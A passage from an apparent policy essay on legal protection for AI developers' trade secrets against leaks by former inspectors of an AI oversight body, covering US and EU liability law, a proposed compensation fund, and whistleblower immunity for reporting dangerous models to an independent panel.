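An AI oversight body's own plans are therefore less well protected than the developers' secrets. If the inspector tells B which tests are coming, her lawyer can argue that she, like Wada, revealed regulatory information. A's training method is better protected because the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a company's confidential business information is its property. Federal law also makes theft of trade secrets a crime, with up to ten years in prison, if the thief means to benefit someone other than the owner and intends or knows that the theft will injure the owner.

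Computer-crime law doesn't fill the gap either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer looked up a licence plate in a database for money. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't broken the federal computer-fraud law, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. An inspector who opens a case file for B's benefit while she still has access is probably in the same position. Once the oversight body closes her access, getting around the block could be a crime, which is another reason to close it promptly.

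Congress could make it an offence to wilfully disclose test plans, without having to call them property. Until it does, an American oversight body should assume that it may have only civil remedies against a former employee who leaks them.

### Who pays the developer

A could sue the inspector, but she may not have enough money to cover its losses. A could also sue B if it can show that B knew, or had reason to know, where the information came from. Damages are hard to calculate. Suppose B saves $10 million by not trying the method that A abandoned. A may have lost no sales, and it had already spent the money on its failed experiments before the leak. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), a federal appeals court threw out an award of about $285 million for the development costs a defendant had avoided, partly because the owner could still use its secrets and they had kept their value. A court that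 followed this reasoning might award A little for the $10 million B saved.

The government that employed the inspector has more money, but it doesn't automatically have to pay. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that Monsanto had given the US Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, so the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation if it takes them. But Monsanto could claim compensation only for data it submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the pesticide law expressly promised confidentiality. For data submitted before or after that period, Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the agency would keep the data secret or refrain from using it, and the general Trade Secrets Act wasn't enough of a promise to create one.

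A developer should therefore want an express promise of confidentiality in the law under which it admits inspectors. Even then, a former inspector's unauthorised remark to B probably isn't a "taking" by the government. *Monsanto* dealt with disclosure and use that Congress had authorised.

A might do better by showing that the agency itself was at fault. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a drug company said the Food and Drug Administration had posted its trade secrets on a public website, and an appeals court let its claim for damages go forward. The people responsible were still working for the government, though, and American law generally makes the government liable only for what employees do within the scope of their jobs.

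EU law has a similar limit. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes the Union pay for damage that its institutions or staff cause "in the performance of their duties". The claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a direct link between the breach and the damage. Talking to a colleague at B isn't one of a former official's duties. But if the AI Office had left her access open for weeks after learning of her plans, as the European Banking Authority did with Adam Farkas, A could argue that the office's carelessness caused the loss.

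The best-known award for a breach of confidence by the European Commission went to Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. In 1973 he gave the Commission evidence that the company was breaking competition rules. The Commission later passed documents to Roche that helped it identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the EU's highest court ordered the Commission to pay half his losses. He had to bear the other half because he had failed to warn the Commission that the documents could identify him and had returned to Switzerland despite the danger.

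Developers covered by an international AI inspectorate would have no such claim if its treaty copied the OPCW's exclusion of liability. Some protection for the inspectorate is reasonable, since one large claim could bankrupt a small organisation. A compensation fund would be fairer than a complete exclusion. If five developers each paid $200,000 a year, the fund would hold $10 million after ten years without a claim, before interest. It could pay a developer up to a fixed limit once an independent panel found that a leak had probably happened, and then try to recover the money from the leaver or her new employer. Developers would still bear the loss from leaks that nobody could prove.

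### Reporting danger without freeing trade secrets

A former inspector should be able to report that an AI developer hid a dangerous test result without being punished, but she shouldn't be able to tell another developer about its training methods and call it whistleblowing. American trade-secret law handles this by protecting disclosures to certain people for a certain purpose.

Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person isn't liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers including the secret in a sealed court filing. The information remains a trade secret, so its owner could still sue someone else who obtained and used it. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with staff and contractors, or they can't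 claim extra damages or legal fees from a person they failed to tell.

In practice, the immunity may not end a lawsuit early. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. The court refused to dismiss the company's claim because it didn't yet have the facts to decide whether he had taken the documents solely to report wrongdoing. An inspector might therefore have to pay for part of a lawsuit before the immunity protected her.

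The immunity also has gaps that matter for AI. It covers reports of suspected violations of law, but a model can be dangerous without its developer having broken any law. It covers reports to American federal, state and local officials, but not to an international panel. And because it applies only to trade-secret laws, it may not stop an inspectorate from disciplining a whistleblower under its own rules.

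California's SB 53 deals with the first gap for some of the developers' employees. Staff responsible for managing critical safety risks may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The law doesn't cover outside inspectors. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people after they leave a job and applies to breaches of the AI Act. It also allows disclosure to the public in some cases, such as when there is an imminent danger.

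An inspectorate's staff can't count on a tribunal to create whistleblower protection for them later. Whistleblowing International Network's *CSOs Release Statement on Dr Zambon Tribunal Result* criticises the International Labour Organization's tribunal for not recognising Francesco Zambon, a World Health Organization (WHO) official, as a whistleblower. The WHO's own appeal board had thought he was most likely entitled to protection.

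The independent panel proposed for an AI treaty could model its immunity on the American one, with a few changes. The inspector should be able to report a serious danger as well as a crime, and a reasonable belief should be enough, because she may no longer have access to the evidence. The immunity should protect her from liability under the inspectorate's disciplinary rules, her secrecy agreement and the national laws of every member state. It shouldn't cover breaking into files or giving the panel information unrelated to the danger.

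If she believed that A had concealed a test result, she could give the panel the result, the date and the names of people who knew about it. She could mention the training method if it helped explain the danger. The panel could then obtain records from A and the inspectorate, ask A for its side and order a new test. The panel could warn governments that the model was dangerous without telling them or B how A had trained it.

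Such a panel might have helped both sides in the Douma dispute. Whelan complained to the head of the OPCW, the organisation whose report he was criticising. According to Maté, the OPCW later held his letters against him because they contained "highly protected" information. A panel with access to the whole file could have examined why the toxicologists' opinion was missing and told Whelan whether the evidence gathered after he left answered his concerns.

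The panel should have a deadline, perhaps 30 days, or less if people are in immediate danger. If it misses the deadline, she should be free to take the same report to a named official in a member government or to a legislative committee that can receive secrets. She could also say publicly that she had reported a danger and received no answer, without revealing A's methods or how to get past its filter.
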